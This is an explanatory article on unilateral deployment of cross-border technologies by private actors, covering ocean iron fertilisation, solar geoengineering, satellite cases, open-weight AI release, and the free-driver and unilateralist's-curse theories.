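# Unilateral deployment of powerful transboundary technologies by private actors

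## What counts as deploying a technology across borders without authorisation?

Unilateral deployment means that one actor uses a technology without the agreement of the others it affects. If the technology is powerful enough, those others may live in countries where the actor has no permit and is not regulated. Private individuals have released viruses that spread far beyond their own land, companies have put iron into the ocean and sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide for themselves whether to publish models that people anywhere can run.

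In the summer of 2012, a small indigenous village in British Columbia and the American businessman Russ George used a fishing boat to scatter iron into the Pacific west of the Haida Gwaii islands, as Jones reported in *Canadian government 'knew about sea fertilizing'* (2012). Their company, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, wanted to feed plankton that would in turn feed salmon. It used 100 tonnes of iron sulphate and 20 tonnes of iron oxide, according to the Scottish Government's *Marine & Fisheries News from other organisations* (2014). That autumn, the states party to two treaties on dumping at sea expressed "grave concern", according to the London Convention and London Protocol's *International concern over ocean fertilization received unanimous backing from key meeting* (2012).

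A private actor is a company, club, charity or person that does not act on behalf of a state. Private and state deployment can be hard to tell apart. Stardust Solutions, a start-up that has raised $60 million to develop reflective particles for the upper atmosphere, intends to sell them to governments, according to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025). If a government bought and used the particles, it would be the deployer and Stardust only the supplier.

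The home state is the country under whose jurisdiction or control the private actor operates. An affected state experiences the effects but has no direct control over the actor. These terms correspond to the "State of origin" and the "State likely to be affected" in draft articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001 (Centre for International Law, *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2001). The two states need not share a border. An actor can have more than one home state, because the State of origin may be the country where the act takes place or a country that has jurisdiction over it for some other reason. For example, an American company that launches balloons in Mexico has to deal with both governments.

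A transboundary effect is one that occurs in another country or in an area belonging to no country, such as the high seas or the stratosphere above them. The 2001 articles are narrower because they cover only harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, as the Institut de Droit International (2023) has pointed out. They would not cover iron that damages only a patch of the high seas. They also require that an activity cause harm through its "physical consequences", a condition that fits a biological virus more easily than software. Their definition of risk is broad, however, and includes a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm.

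### Four meanings of "unauthorised"

Authorisation is permission that a body with legal power over the activity gives beforehand. People call a deployment unauthorised in four quite different situations:

- Nobody required permission. The American start-up Make Sunsets releases sulphur dioxide from balloons, and US federal law obliges it only to file a report.
- An authority required permission and the actor did not ask. Canada's environment ministry said that it never received an application for the 2012 iron release.
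- The actor asked, the authority refused, and the actor went ahead. Swarm Technologies of California launched four small satellites from India after the American regulator had turned it down.
- One state gave permission and others never agreed. The same regulator has since approved a satellite with a large mirror for reflecting sunlight onto the Earth at night.

Make Sunsets practises solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. Congress has passed no law solely on that subject, according to *Government Action*, a page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, but an older statute on weather modification applies. It requires anyone planning such an activity to report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least ten days ahead. NOAA tracks the activity but does not regulate it. The fine for knowingly and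 wilfully failing to report is at most $10,000, according to *Weather Modification* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The auditors estimated that over half of the reports on file contain errors.

A deployment that needs no permission from one government may need it from another, or from the same government later. The GAO found that all ten US states with reported weather modification had their own approval process, and that three states had banned the practice by July 2025. Make Sunsets flew balloons over Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded by banning such deployments above its territory, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. The company was still trading in December 2026 and reported $527,318 in cash in unaudited figures, according to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

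In the iron case, the parties disagreed about whether the company needed permission, as NEWS1130's *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean* (2012) reported. A spokesman for the environment minister said the ministry had warned the company that depositing iron would violate the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, inside or outside the 200-nautical-mile limit, unless it served legitimate research. The company answered that its project was lawful research that complied with the Law of the Sea Convention. According to Jones's report, the project's organisers added that officials had known of the plan and had not stopped it. Knowing about a plan is not the same as authorising it, but a government that knows and does nothing weakens its later complaint.

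Canada's present guidance makes the second situation look more like an outright prohibition. Under the Government of Canada's *Disposal at sea*, Canadians may fertilise the ocean, at home or on the high seas, only as legitimate scientific research. The ministry decides whether a project qualifies, and a project that yields direct financial gains does not. There is no procedure for permitting any other kind of fertilisation. iNFOnews' *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges* reports that the Haida company hoped to profit from carbon capture. A company with that aim would have no permit to apply for today.

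Swarm is the clearest of the four cases. ARRL's *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case* (2019) reports that the company applied in April 2017 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio in the United States, and that the FCC refused in December. Swarm launched the satellites the next month on an Indian government rocket and later agreed to pay a $900,000 fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Move fast and break things,' satellite edition* (2018). Launching from abroad let Swarm get around the refusal, but the FCC could still fine the company because it was based in California.

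A deployment can be lawful at home and still be unilateral towards other countries, as the mirror satellite shows. Reflect Orbital, another Californian start-up, plans to unfold a reflector of 18 by 18 metres some 625 kilometres up and steer a beam about five kilometres wide across the ground, according to TechSpot's *FCC approves giant mirror satellite designed to beam sunlight to Earth*. The FCC approved the satellite's radio equipment but disclaimed any "regulatory authority over the licensing and operation of a solar reflector", according to the approval quoted in SlashGear's *Reflect Orbital Approved To Launch A Mirrored Satellite For Sunlight Redirection*. The approval covers one satellite, but the company has talked of 50,000 by 2035. Reflect Orbital has promised to obtain the consent of local authorities before it lights an area and to avoid observatories, but it has not negotiated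 these terms with the countries beneath the satellite's near-polar orbit.

No international body can authorise solar geoengineering on everyone's behalf. Talati finds no United Nations agency or other international institution that is able and willing to govern even the research. The UN Environment Assembly has received two draft resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither (Lazard, 2026, *Planetary Power*).

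Ocean fertilisation, which means adding a nutrient such as iron to seawater to make plankton grow, is at least covered by some soft law, meaning decisions and resolutions that states adopt without making them legally binding. In 2008 the parties to the two dumping treaties resolved that they should not allow ocean fertilisation except for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they agreed on a framework for judging which proposals qualify. Canada follows both texts and applies them to private actors through its own environmental statute. The 2001 draft articles would go further. The home state would have to require its prior authorisation for any risky activity, notify the affected state, and delay its decision for up to six months while awaiting a reply. As of July 2015, the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on those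 articles.

### What keeps the effect going

Once an actor has deployed a technology, how long others have to respond depends on what sustains its effect. Some technologies need continuous effort, some have an effect that fades after a single application, some spread by themselves, and some consist of information that anyone can copy.

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a form of solar geoengineering that spreads reflective particles, or gases that form them, in the stratosphere. Sulphur particles typically last 12 to 18 months there, compared with days to weeks in the lower air, according to Roberts (2026) in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*. Lazard writes that cooling could begin within months of a large deployment, but the deployer would have to keep sending up material to maintain it. A government that wants to intervene therefore has many chances to do so, and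 if the flights stop, the particles are largely gone within a year or two.

This holds best in the early stages. If SAI had masked much warming for decades while greenhouse gases kept accumulating, a sudden stop would let temperatures rise rapidly. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in *Geoengineering*, count this danger, known as termination shock, among the global catastrophic risks of geoengineering. The longer and more heavily someone uses SAI, the less a government can rely on ending it. Stopping also doesn't restore a harvest that failed because the rains shifted in the meantime.

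Iron added to the ocean acts as a single dose. Plankton take it up or it sinks, and the bloom dies away after some weeks or months unless more is added. Nobody can remove the iron once it is in the water, so an authority has to act before the boat sails or between loads. In 2012 the iron was released in July and August, and the treaty parties met from 29 October to 2 November, after the releases had ended. A temporary bloom may still do harm, and the parties warned that ocean fertilisation could have "widespread, long-lasting, and severe impacts".

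A virus spreads without further help from the person who released it. If every infected animal infects three others, the tenth round alone produces about 59,000 new cases (3^10). Containment is most likely to work in the first few rounds, when hardly anyone has noticed the outbreak. Later, authorities can vaccinate, cull or wait for immunity, but they cannot undo the release. In 1952 a French landowner infected rabbits on his own estate with the myxoma virus, and by the following year it had reached Britain.

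Software can be copied at almost no cost, and how a developer releases an AI model determines who can copy it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. With hosted access, people can use the model only through the developer's servers, and the developer can limit or withdraw that use. Unlike a virus, an open-weight model spreads only if people choose to copy it. But the copies do not decay, and one on a private disk is enough to restart distribution, so an outside authority's opportunity to respond is mostly before publication. Hosted access is closer to stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) because it requires continuous effort to run the servers and ends when the developer shuts them down, although the shutdown does not undo what users have already done with the model.

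Persistence and spread determine whether someone can still correct a misjudgement after the release, but they don't measure how much damage a deployment does. Make Sunsets had reported releasing about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide by May 2025, which the EPA calls an extraordinarily low amount, and a published AI model may never hurt anyone.

### Deliberate use and ordinary pollution

Unilateral deployment differs from ordinary cross-border pollution because the actor releases the technology on purpose. Factories, ships and power stations sent pollution across borders long before any of these cases, and in far greater quantities. Roberts puts the warming that particles from human activity currently mask at around 0.5°C, though estimates vary widely. But that effect is a by-product of making something else, and the polluter can often keep the product and fit a filter or change the fuel. Make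 Sunsets sells the release from its balloons, so filtering it out would leave the company without a product.

Motive seems to make no difference to the physical harm from very small releases, because the atmosphere responds to sulphur in the same way whatever the reason for releasing it. Talati describes outdoor experiments that have met fierce opposition despite using roughly a kilogram of particles, far less than a plane emits in one flight, while planes keep flying. Motive matters more when the people behind a release intend to scale it up, because an actor who wants the effect will look for the place where each tonne achieves most. SAI would put sulphur in the stratosphere because it lasts tens of times longer there than near the ground.

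A deployment can be deliberate without being aimed at anyone abroad. The Haida company wanted salmon, and the French landowner wanted fewer rabbits on his estate. Large-scale solar geoengineering, by contrast, would be aimed at other countries too, since its purpose is to cool the whole planet. An AI developer may publish a model to win customers in its own country, or to serve a single hospital system, and people elsewhere can download it the same day. Talati, who compares AI with geoengineering from the geoengineering side, observes that AI has proliferated without any shared global framework for governing it. A published model's effects on another country depend largely on what its users choose to do, so it is hard to identify the affected states beforehand.

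## Why can one actor's decision bind everyone?

One actor's decision binds everyone when that actor can afford to deploy a technology alone and nobody else can stop or undo it in time. Two theories explain why the others may end up worse off. In the free-driver theory, actors want different amounts of the technology, and the one who wants the most determines how much is deployed. In the unilateralist's curse, all the actors want the common good but judge the technology differently, and the most optimistic one goes ahead. Better information can resolve only the second kind of disagreement, because in the first the actors have different interests.

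### The free driver

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs a country a great deal and benefits everybody, so each country has a reason to free ride, leaving the effort to others. Barrett (2007) pointed out in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* that solar geoengineering reverses this incentive. A single country could offset its own emissions and everyone else's, and the estimates he cited put the cost between about $1 billion and $8 billion a year.

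Barrett expects some country to go ahead with the cooling if even one would gain more from it than the whole project costs. It need not be the country with the most to gain, since any country whose benefit exceeds the cost would rather pay than go without. He used an estimate that climate change would cost the United States the equivalent of $2.5 billion a year. If the project cost $1 billion, the United States would gain by cooling the whole planet at its own expense. If it cost $8 billion, the United States would lose money by acting alone and would need partners. Such a coalition might never form, because no member gains by starting alone.

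The actor in Barrett's condition could also be an individual, because B can include a rich person's satisfaction at having saved the planet. The political scientist David Victor called this person "Greenfinger", a "self-appointed protector of the planet" who needs only a small fraction of Bill Gates's bank balance (quoted in The Daily Wire's *Greenfinger Environmentalist Seeking to Cool Planet by Polluting Stratosphere*). But in *On the Regulation of Geo-engineering* (2008), Victor also expected real projects to cost much more than people then thought, because the deployer would have to add other measures to offset the side effects. A higher C would mean that fewer people could afford to deploy the technology alone.

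Weitzman (2015) modeled the idea formally in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. Each country has a preferred level of cooling, producing it costs nothing, and nobody can remove what another country has added. Suppose three countries want 0, 0.5 and 1 degree. The second and third both have a reason to add cooling until the total reaches 0.5. The second then stops, but the third adds another half-degree, which the other two cannot remove. The world gets 1 degree of cooling, and would get the same amount if another hundred countries wanted none.

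Weitzman notes that this outcome may still be better than no cooling at all. The free driver overshoots, but most people may have wanted much of its cooling. For example, if the middle actor wanted 0.9 degrees, and each degree too much did one and a half times as much harm as each degree too little, the full degree would cause the three actors 1.65 units of harm in total, while doing nothing would cause 1.9.

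### Weitzman's voting rule

Weitzman proposed setting the level of cooling by vote instead. The majority needed to increase it depends on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. Suppose a degree too much harms a person three times as much as a degree too little. A slight increase then does 3 units of harm to each person who already has enough cooling and 1 unit of good to each person who wants more. It does more good than harm only if the people who want more outnumber the rest by over three to one, so an increase should need three quarters of the votes.

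Let λ be the harm from one unit too much, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from one unit too little. Raising the level requires a share λ of the votes, and lowering it requires 1 − λ. Weitzman proved that, under his assumptions, such a vote settles on the level that does the least total harm.

With λ at three quarters and equal votes, the three actors who want 0, 0.5 and 1 degree of cooling end up with none. Two of them would vote to go from 0 to 0.5 degrees, but they hold only two thirds of the votes and need three quarters. Total harm is 1.5 units with no cooling, compared with 2 at 0.5 degrees and 4.5 at 1 degree. If too much cooling and too little were equally harmful, a simple majority would be enough and the actors would choose 0.5 degrees.

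Weitzman called his choice of three quarters somewhat arbitrary and thought a more cautious person might prefer four fifths, or a less cautious one two thirds. He imagined a world assembly in which countries have votes in proportion to their population. He thought this would be easier than negotiating emissions in one respect, because countries would not first have to agree on who pays. But he described the plan as almost surely naive and had no good answer to why a country would accept such a limit on its sovereignty. His proof holds only if everyone has the same ratio of harms, which is unlikely if some countries fear drought and others mainly fear heat. A private deployer would have no seat in the assembly, so the vote would restrain it only if a government enforced the result.

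The most eager actor gets its way only if the others cannot respond. Weitzman assumed that undoing the cooling would be difficult, and wrote that the outcome would be undefined if everyone could freely reverse it. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) models countries that can undo it. That ability might deter a free driver, or the two sides might both pay to push the temperature in opposite directions. Weitzman's model also leaves out payments, sanctions and military threats. Powerful states could use all of these to influence a small state or a company, but a group of poor countries could do much less to influence a large state.

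### The unilateralist's curse

Free drivers would disagree even if they knew everything. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), by contrast, describes a problem that arises among people who share a goal. Each of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it does good overall. They have to estimate whether it does, and their estimates contain errors. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one overestimates the benefit badly enough to go ahead. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value.

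One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s only a handful of governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. The staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They pieced together the mechanism and published it, which ended the secrecy regardless of what those governments wanted. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

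To calculate the risk, let V be the true value of an action, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then goes ahead by mistake only if its error exceeds +1, and the probability p of that is about 16%. It holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

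1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 58% with five actors, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty, the number of nations in a geoengineering scenario that Bostrom and colleagues describe. The calculation assumes that no actor is selfish and that no actor's errors are biased towards action. The group is still biased towards action because one actor's decision to go ahead overrides any number of decisions not to.

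The result depends on how large the harm is compared with the spread of the errors. With ten actors and the same spread as before, someone takes an action worth −2 in 21% of cases, and an action worth −3 in only about 1%. So where people can judge an action fairly well, most of the harmful actions taken are only mildly bad. But if the errors were three times as large, the chance that someone takes an action worth −3 would be back at 82%. Errors of that size are more plausible for a technology that nobody has tried at scale.

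Real actors also share some errors, since they read the same studies and consult the same experts. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that information in actual cases is unlikely to be independent. The table gives the chance that at least one actor takes the action worth −1 when the errors are correlated.

| Correlation between errors | One actor | Five actors | Ten actors |
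|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 26% | 30% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% | 16% |

If the actors who could deploy a technology all think alike, counting them exaggerates the danger, because ten actors with identical errors behave like one. They also cannot correct each other, since anyone they might ask for a second opinion has made the same mistake.

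### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who acts for the common good and could go ahead alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three models for applying it.

In the collective deliberation model, the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If five actors with independent errors averaged their estimates of the action worth −1, the average would be above zero only about 1% of the time. But actors may not know who the others are, and talking takes time. Sharing information can also be the disputed action itself, as when scientists wonder whether to disclose how to make a virus more dangerous. And people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

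In the meta-rationality model, each actor corrects its own estimate without consulting anyone. An actor's decision makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so it should estimate the action's value on the assumption that it is the most optimistic member of the group. Experienced bidders similarly bid less than they think an object is worth.

To bring the risk for ten independent actors back down to 16%, each would have to demand an estimate of about +1.1 instead of anything above 0. Each would then go ahead wrongly only 1.7% of the time. If the action were good, with a true value of +1, at least one of the ten would still clear the higher bar in more than 99% of cases, compared with 84% for a single actor with a bar of zero. Having many independent actors is therefore an advantage if all of them are cautious enough. Bostrom and colleagues also calculated that when good and bad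 opportunities are equally common, the best bar is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

Some actors have only a crude signal to go on. In an example from the 2013 version, each sees a green or a red light that is right three times out of four. If ten independent actors all went ahead on green, at least one would launch a harmful project 94% of the time. If each instead acted on a random one in five green lights, that would fall to 40%, and a good project would still proceed 80% of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, found that if identical actors like these settle on the best strategy they can all share, none can do better by departing from it alone.

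The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is a problem of naive actors, since altruists who understood their situation would not simply act on their own impression. The essay accepts the original mathematics, but it also finds that rational altruists do not always escape the error as their number grows and would do far better by voting. Correcting for the curse is hard in practice because an actor has to know roughly how many others could act and how much their information overlaps. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations reliably.

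The moral deference model depends less on people's reasoning. Actors may keep their own opinions but let the group, or someone the group accepts, decide what to do. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because one person's errors are as likely to favour caution as action. A majority vote does better, since five independent actors would approve the action worth −1 only about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one of them goes ahead when each decides alone.

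American microbiologists deferred in this way in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on safety guidelines. Where no such procedure exists, actors can defer to the law, but national law doesn't settle the matter for a technology that crosses borders. The country with the most favourable view of the technology is the most likely to allow it, so the curse also applies to governments. Swarm, for example, launched its satellites from India after the American regulator refused them.

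Someone also has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among the actors able to deploy the technology, and they acknowledge the difficulty with this. If two of three capable actors are in favour, the vote approves deployment even if millions of affected people are against it. The vote also leaves out anyone who considered the technology, thought it a bad idea and never built it. Both omissions make approval more likely, and for a transboundary technology, leaving out people who can't deploy it would exclude almost everybody in the affected states.

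### When one refusal is enough

Giving every affected state a veto would create the opposite problem. Suppose an action is worth +1 and ten actors must all agree to it. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing, and their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will block the action. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

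Barrett's account of the last known smallpox virus shows how much influence a few holders can have. The only known stocks were in one American and one Russian laboratory when the World Health Organization polled its 190 members in 1998. Russia wanted to keep its samples, and the United States, Britain, France and Italy were undecided. The other 74 countries that replied favoured destroying the stocks. In 1999 the United States decided to keep its own, and the members agreed by acclamation to let both countries keep the virus for research. Barrett regards this as a better process than a decision by a few countries without consultation, although the outcome gave the two holders more of what they wanted than it gave the 74.

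Under a majority or supermajority rule, no single actor can force a deployment or prevent it. Weitzman's analysis shows that the right threshold differs between technologies, because the worse an overdose is compared with a missed benefit, the closer the rule should come to unanimity.

### How often does the curse matter?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already deals with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should pass it on even if the screening shows possible side effects, because several later stages of testing exist to catch them. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong also doubts that a single city would start a global geoengineering project over the world's objections. He expects long negotiations, like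 those over pollution, that would make the parties share information and compare their estimates.

Armstrong makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies. He gives leaded petrol as an example, since governments in the 1920s had little ability to catch a harmful pollutant. He also says future AI combines all three. Large-scale solar geoengineering fits the exceptions better than the rule, because no international body is able and willing to govern it.

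Armstrong's examples depend on a later check that limits the harm from a bad decision. A bad drug candidate fails in trials, and a bad business idea mainly ruins its investors. A self-spreading virus, however, may be beyond anyone's control before negotiations begin. Stratospheric particles give governments more time, so his confidence in negotiation is more reasonable in that case.

More broadly, Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following the principle in the past would have done more good than harm. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. The 2013 version of the paper added that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

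"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers three replies. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget those who failed. Past societies may also have been so hostile to dissent that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 version admits that, in that case, removing the curse while the pressure to conform remains could make matters worse. Finally, humanity may have been lucky with what was in effect one long bet on science.

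*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, turns this concession into an objection. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for hand-washing. The essay argues that anyone who departs from the consensus already faces punishment, loss of funding and the difficulty of finding a better idea. It concludes that a general rule of conformity would slow progress everywhere, and that people who want to stop something should argue about its specific harms.

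The last point is sound, because the number of actors who could deploy a technology does not show whether it is harmful. But the essay cites famous successes without counting failures, so it cannot show that acting alone does good on balance. Its examples are also a poor guide to transboundary technology. Semmelweis could have stopped washing his hands if he had been wrong, and Tubman and her opponents, who were defending slavery, were not making different estimates of the same good. One reader replied to the essay that new technologies increasingly have global and irreversible effects. Another objected that earlier generations could have said the same about their own inventions.

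### Profit and fame

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but companies want revenue and some individuals want recognition. The free-driver theory doesn't depend on that assumption. It requires only an actor that wants more deployment than the others do and can pay for it. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N still holds for actors who decide independently, but private motives change p, the probability that each one acts.

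Suppose an actor gets a private reward for going ahead, worth 0.5 on the same scale as the harm. It will then accept an action it believes is slightly harmful, as long as its estimate of the action's value is above −0.5. For the action worth −1, the chance that one actor goes ahead rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does rises from 58% to 84%. Fame can have the same effect. Bostrom and colleagues observe that scientists are honoured for being first, which is a reason not to wait for the others to agree.

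Private interest can also discourage action. A company may ignore a beneficial technology because it cannot charge for it, and the fear of lawsuits may stop a deployment that would have done good. If the actors' interests differ from the common good, it no longer follows that they will act too often, because that depends on who bears the harm. A company that sells a release at home while the damage falls on people abroad has a reason to act too often.

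The profit motive weakens the remedies more than it weakens the arithmetic. The principle of conformity applies only to people who are acting for the common good. Averaging everyone's estimates might convince an altruist that the project is harmful, but a company that earns money from going ahead could agree with the average and still proceed. It might even hide unfavourable data from the others. To stop the company, someone has to take the decision away from it or make going ahead less rewarding. The profit motive has one advantage, which is that a company selling cooling will stop when its customers stop paying, while a convinced benefactor may continue until their money runs out.

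## Could a company or a billionaire cool the planet alone?

A company or a billionaire acting alone probably could not cool the planet by a whole degree, or keep cooling it for long if the United States or China objected. They would need aircraft that nobody has built, engines from firms that depend on their governments, and runways in several countries, and these would be harder to get than the money. A smaller or cruder scheme would be easier, as would one backed by a friendly government.

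### Lifting the sulphur

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) estimate that making the world 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be would take between one million and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year. Aircraft would have to release the sulphur well above the tropopause, the boundary between the lower air, where rain washes particles out, and the stratosphere. To cover the whole globe, they would have to release it over the tropics and subtropics, where the tropopause is highest. The target altitude there is about 20 kilometres, and airliners fly at little more than half that height.

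No aircraft in service can do this job. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, asked the manufacturers and found that modified business jets, which an influential earlier study had relied on, cannot climb above about 16 kilometres. Fighters can reach 18 kilometres briefly but cannot cruise there. NASA's high-altitude research planes can, but they carry only about a tonne each, so delivering each tonne would cost at least thirty times as much as with a purpose-built tanker.

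Balloons also reach the right height, but they cost about $40,000 a tonne, 28 times as much as the tanker. Smith and Wagner assume that a programme would lift 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in its first year, which would cost $8 billion by balloon and about $0.3 billion by tanker.

Smith and Wagner's tanker would weigh about as much as a large single-aisle airliner but have twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board to produce 50 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Each flight would last five hours, including one at altitude. Smith and Wagner expected development to take about seven years and cost $2.35 billion. They then worked out a programme that would grow steadily and halve the rate of further warming.

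| Year of programme | Aircraft | Flights | Sulphur (million tonnes) | Cooling | Cost that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4,007 | 0.1 | 0.02°C | $0.3 billion |
| 5 | 34 | 20,036 | 0.5 | 0.10°C | $1.4 billion |
| 10 | 65 | 40,073 | 1.0 | 0.20°C | $2.8 billion |
| 15 | 95 | 60,109 | 1.5 | 0.30°C | $4.1 billion |

The figures for cooling are less certain than those for flights. Published estimates of how much sunlight a tonne of sulphur keeps out differ more than tenfold, and Smith and Wagner chose a value near the low end.

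### Who could pay?

The programme costs about $2.25 billion a year on average. That is within the range Barrett cited in 2007, but his range was for offsetting everyone's emissions, and this programme cools the planet by only 0.3°C after 15 years. If the cooling grows in proportion to the sulphur, a full degree would take five million tonnes, 200,000 flights and about $14 billion a year. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit* gives a similar figure, perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion a year.

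A few people could afford that for a while. Horton and colleagues doubt that a private actor could carry out a large deployment, but they accept that the largest corporations and wealthiest individuals may be able to afford the direct cost. Someone with $200 billion to spend could pay $14 billion a year for about 14 years. Termination shock would follow unless someone else then took over the payments.

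These estimates cover aircraft and flights. Monitoring the results might add $3 billion a year, if the US budget for global change research is a fair guide. *The social costs of solar radiation management* (Bronsther and Xu, 2025) estimates that the side effects of SAI could cost other people between nothing and $809 billion a year. A private deployer would not pay for that harm unless a court or government forced it to.

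The aircraft may also be getting cheaper. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* describes the IR-1, an uncrewed aircraft designed by a small company, Iris Aero. The company's founder, John Langford, says he could build two prototypes in three years for about $120 million. Preparing the design for mass production would take another three years and $1 billion. A fleet of 267 would lift a million tons of material a year. It would cost $5.34 billion to buy and about $930 million a year to fly. The yearly figure excludes airbases, insurance and the material.

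The fleet's million tons would provide a tenth of a degree of cooling at most, since SRM360 notes that researchers commonly model ten million tons or more for 1°C. The figures for the fleet are Iris Aero's estimates for its own product, and the company does not expect to publish the design until early 2027.

### Engines, runways and governments

Horton and colleagues conclude that about ten states could build the fleet needed for 1°C of cooling by 2050: the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. These countries have the leading makers of airframes and jet engines. The makers depend heavily on their governments for orders and political support, so Horton and colleagues think they would not work on a project their government opposed. A billionaire could offer Boeing or Rolls-Royce a large contract, but it probably wouldn't make up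 for losing a defence ministry's business.

This argument is weaker for the airframe than for the engine. Smith and Wagner thought the production run too small to interest the biggest manufacturers and expected specialists in experimental aircraft to build the tanker. The late billionaire Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, funded Stratolaunch, an aircraft with more than six times the tanker's maximum take-off weight and a reported budget of $300 million.

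Engines are harder to get because so few companies make suitable ones. General Electric told Smith and Wagner that its F118 would be adequate, but that engine powers the American stealth bomber, and Smith has since said the military probably wouldn't sell it. The IR-1 would use a Rolls-Royce engine that also flies on some business jets. Horton told SRM360 by email that Rolls-Royce is still part of the American and British defence industries, which limits who could start such a project. The fleet of 267 aircraft would need 534 engines, and both governments would probably notice an order of that size.

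The aircraft would also need bases. Smith and Wagner place them near 15 and 30 degrees north and south of the equator, roughly from Houston to the northern tip of Uruguay, and no single country spans that distance. Six of the ten states already have access to airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, according to Horton and colleagues, and most of the others could probably arrange it. A company would have to persuade each host government, and any of them could later withdraw permission.

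Even a state with the aircraft and runways might have to stop if others objected strongly. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China are powerful enough to continue despite such objections, and that either could stop any of the other eight states. In 2023 the United States spent $916 billion on defence and China $269 billion, while Russia, in third place, spent $109 billion. India, their example, could probably build the aircraft, but China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug industry imports, and both powers could attack its computer networks. A company would be even less able to resist such pressure.

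The historical evidence for this claim is mixed. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France did not announce that it would stop until 1974, and China continued until 1980. Horton and colleagues count this as a success for the superpowers, because France and China eventually gave in and both probably had American technical help in moving their tests underground. But France held out for 11 years, long enough for the programme in the table to reach 0.22°C of cooling. A determined middle power might therefore do a good deal of cooling alone before it gave in. A company is much less likely to manage this, because its home state can seize its aircraft and arrest its staff.

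### Could someone do it secretly?

A large programme would be very hard to hide, because airliner-sized planes would make about 4,000 flights in the first year alone, from bases in at least two places. Smith and Wagner also considered a less careful deployer working from one Pacific island. Releasing the sulphur directly overhead would cool the planet less per tonne, so the deployer would need more flights. Flying it to better latitudes instead would mean trips of up to 2,000 miles each way, which would roughly double the fleet and the cost.

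Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, conclude that civilian observers in other countries would discover a secret programme long before it was large enough to affect another country's climate. Satellites that already monitor sulphur from individual sources on the ground could pick up the plumes shortly after release, and people could spot the aircraft. Either method would be enough to expose the programme. Small experiments with negligible effects at the surface could easily stay secret.

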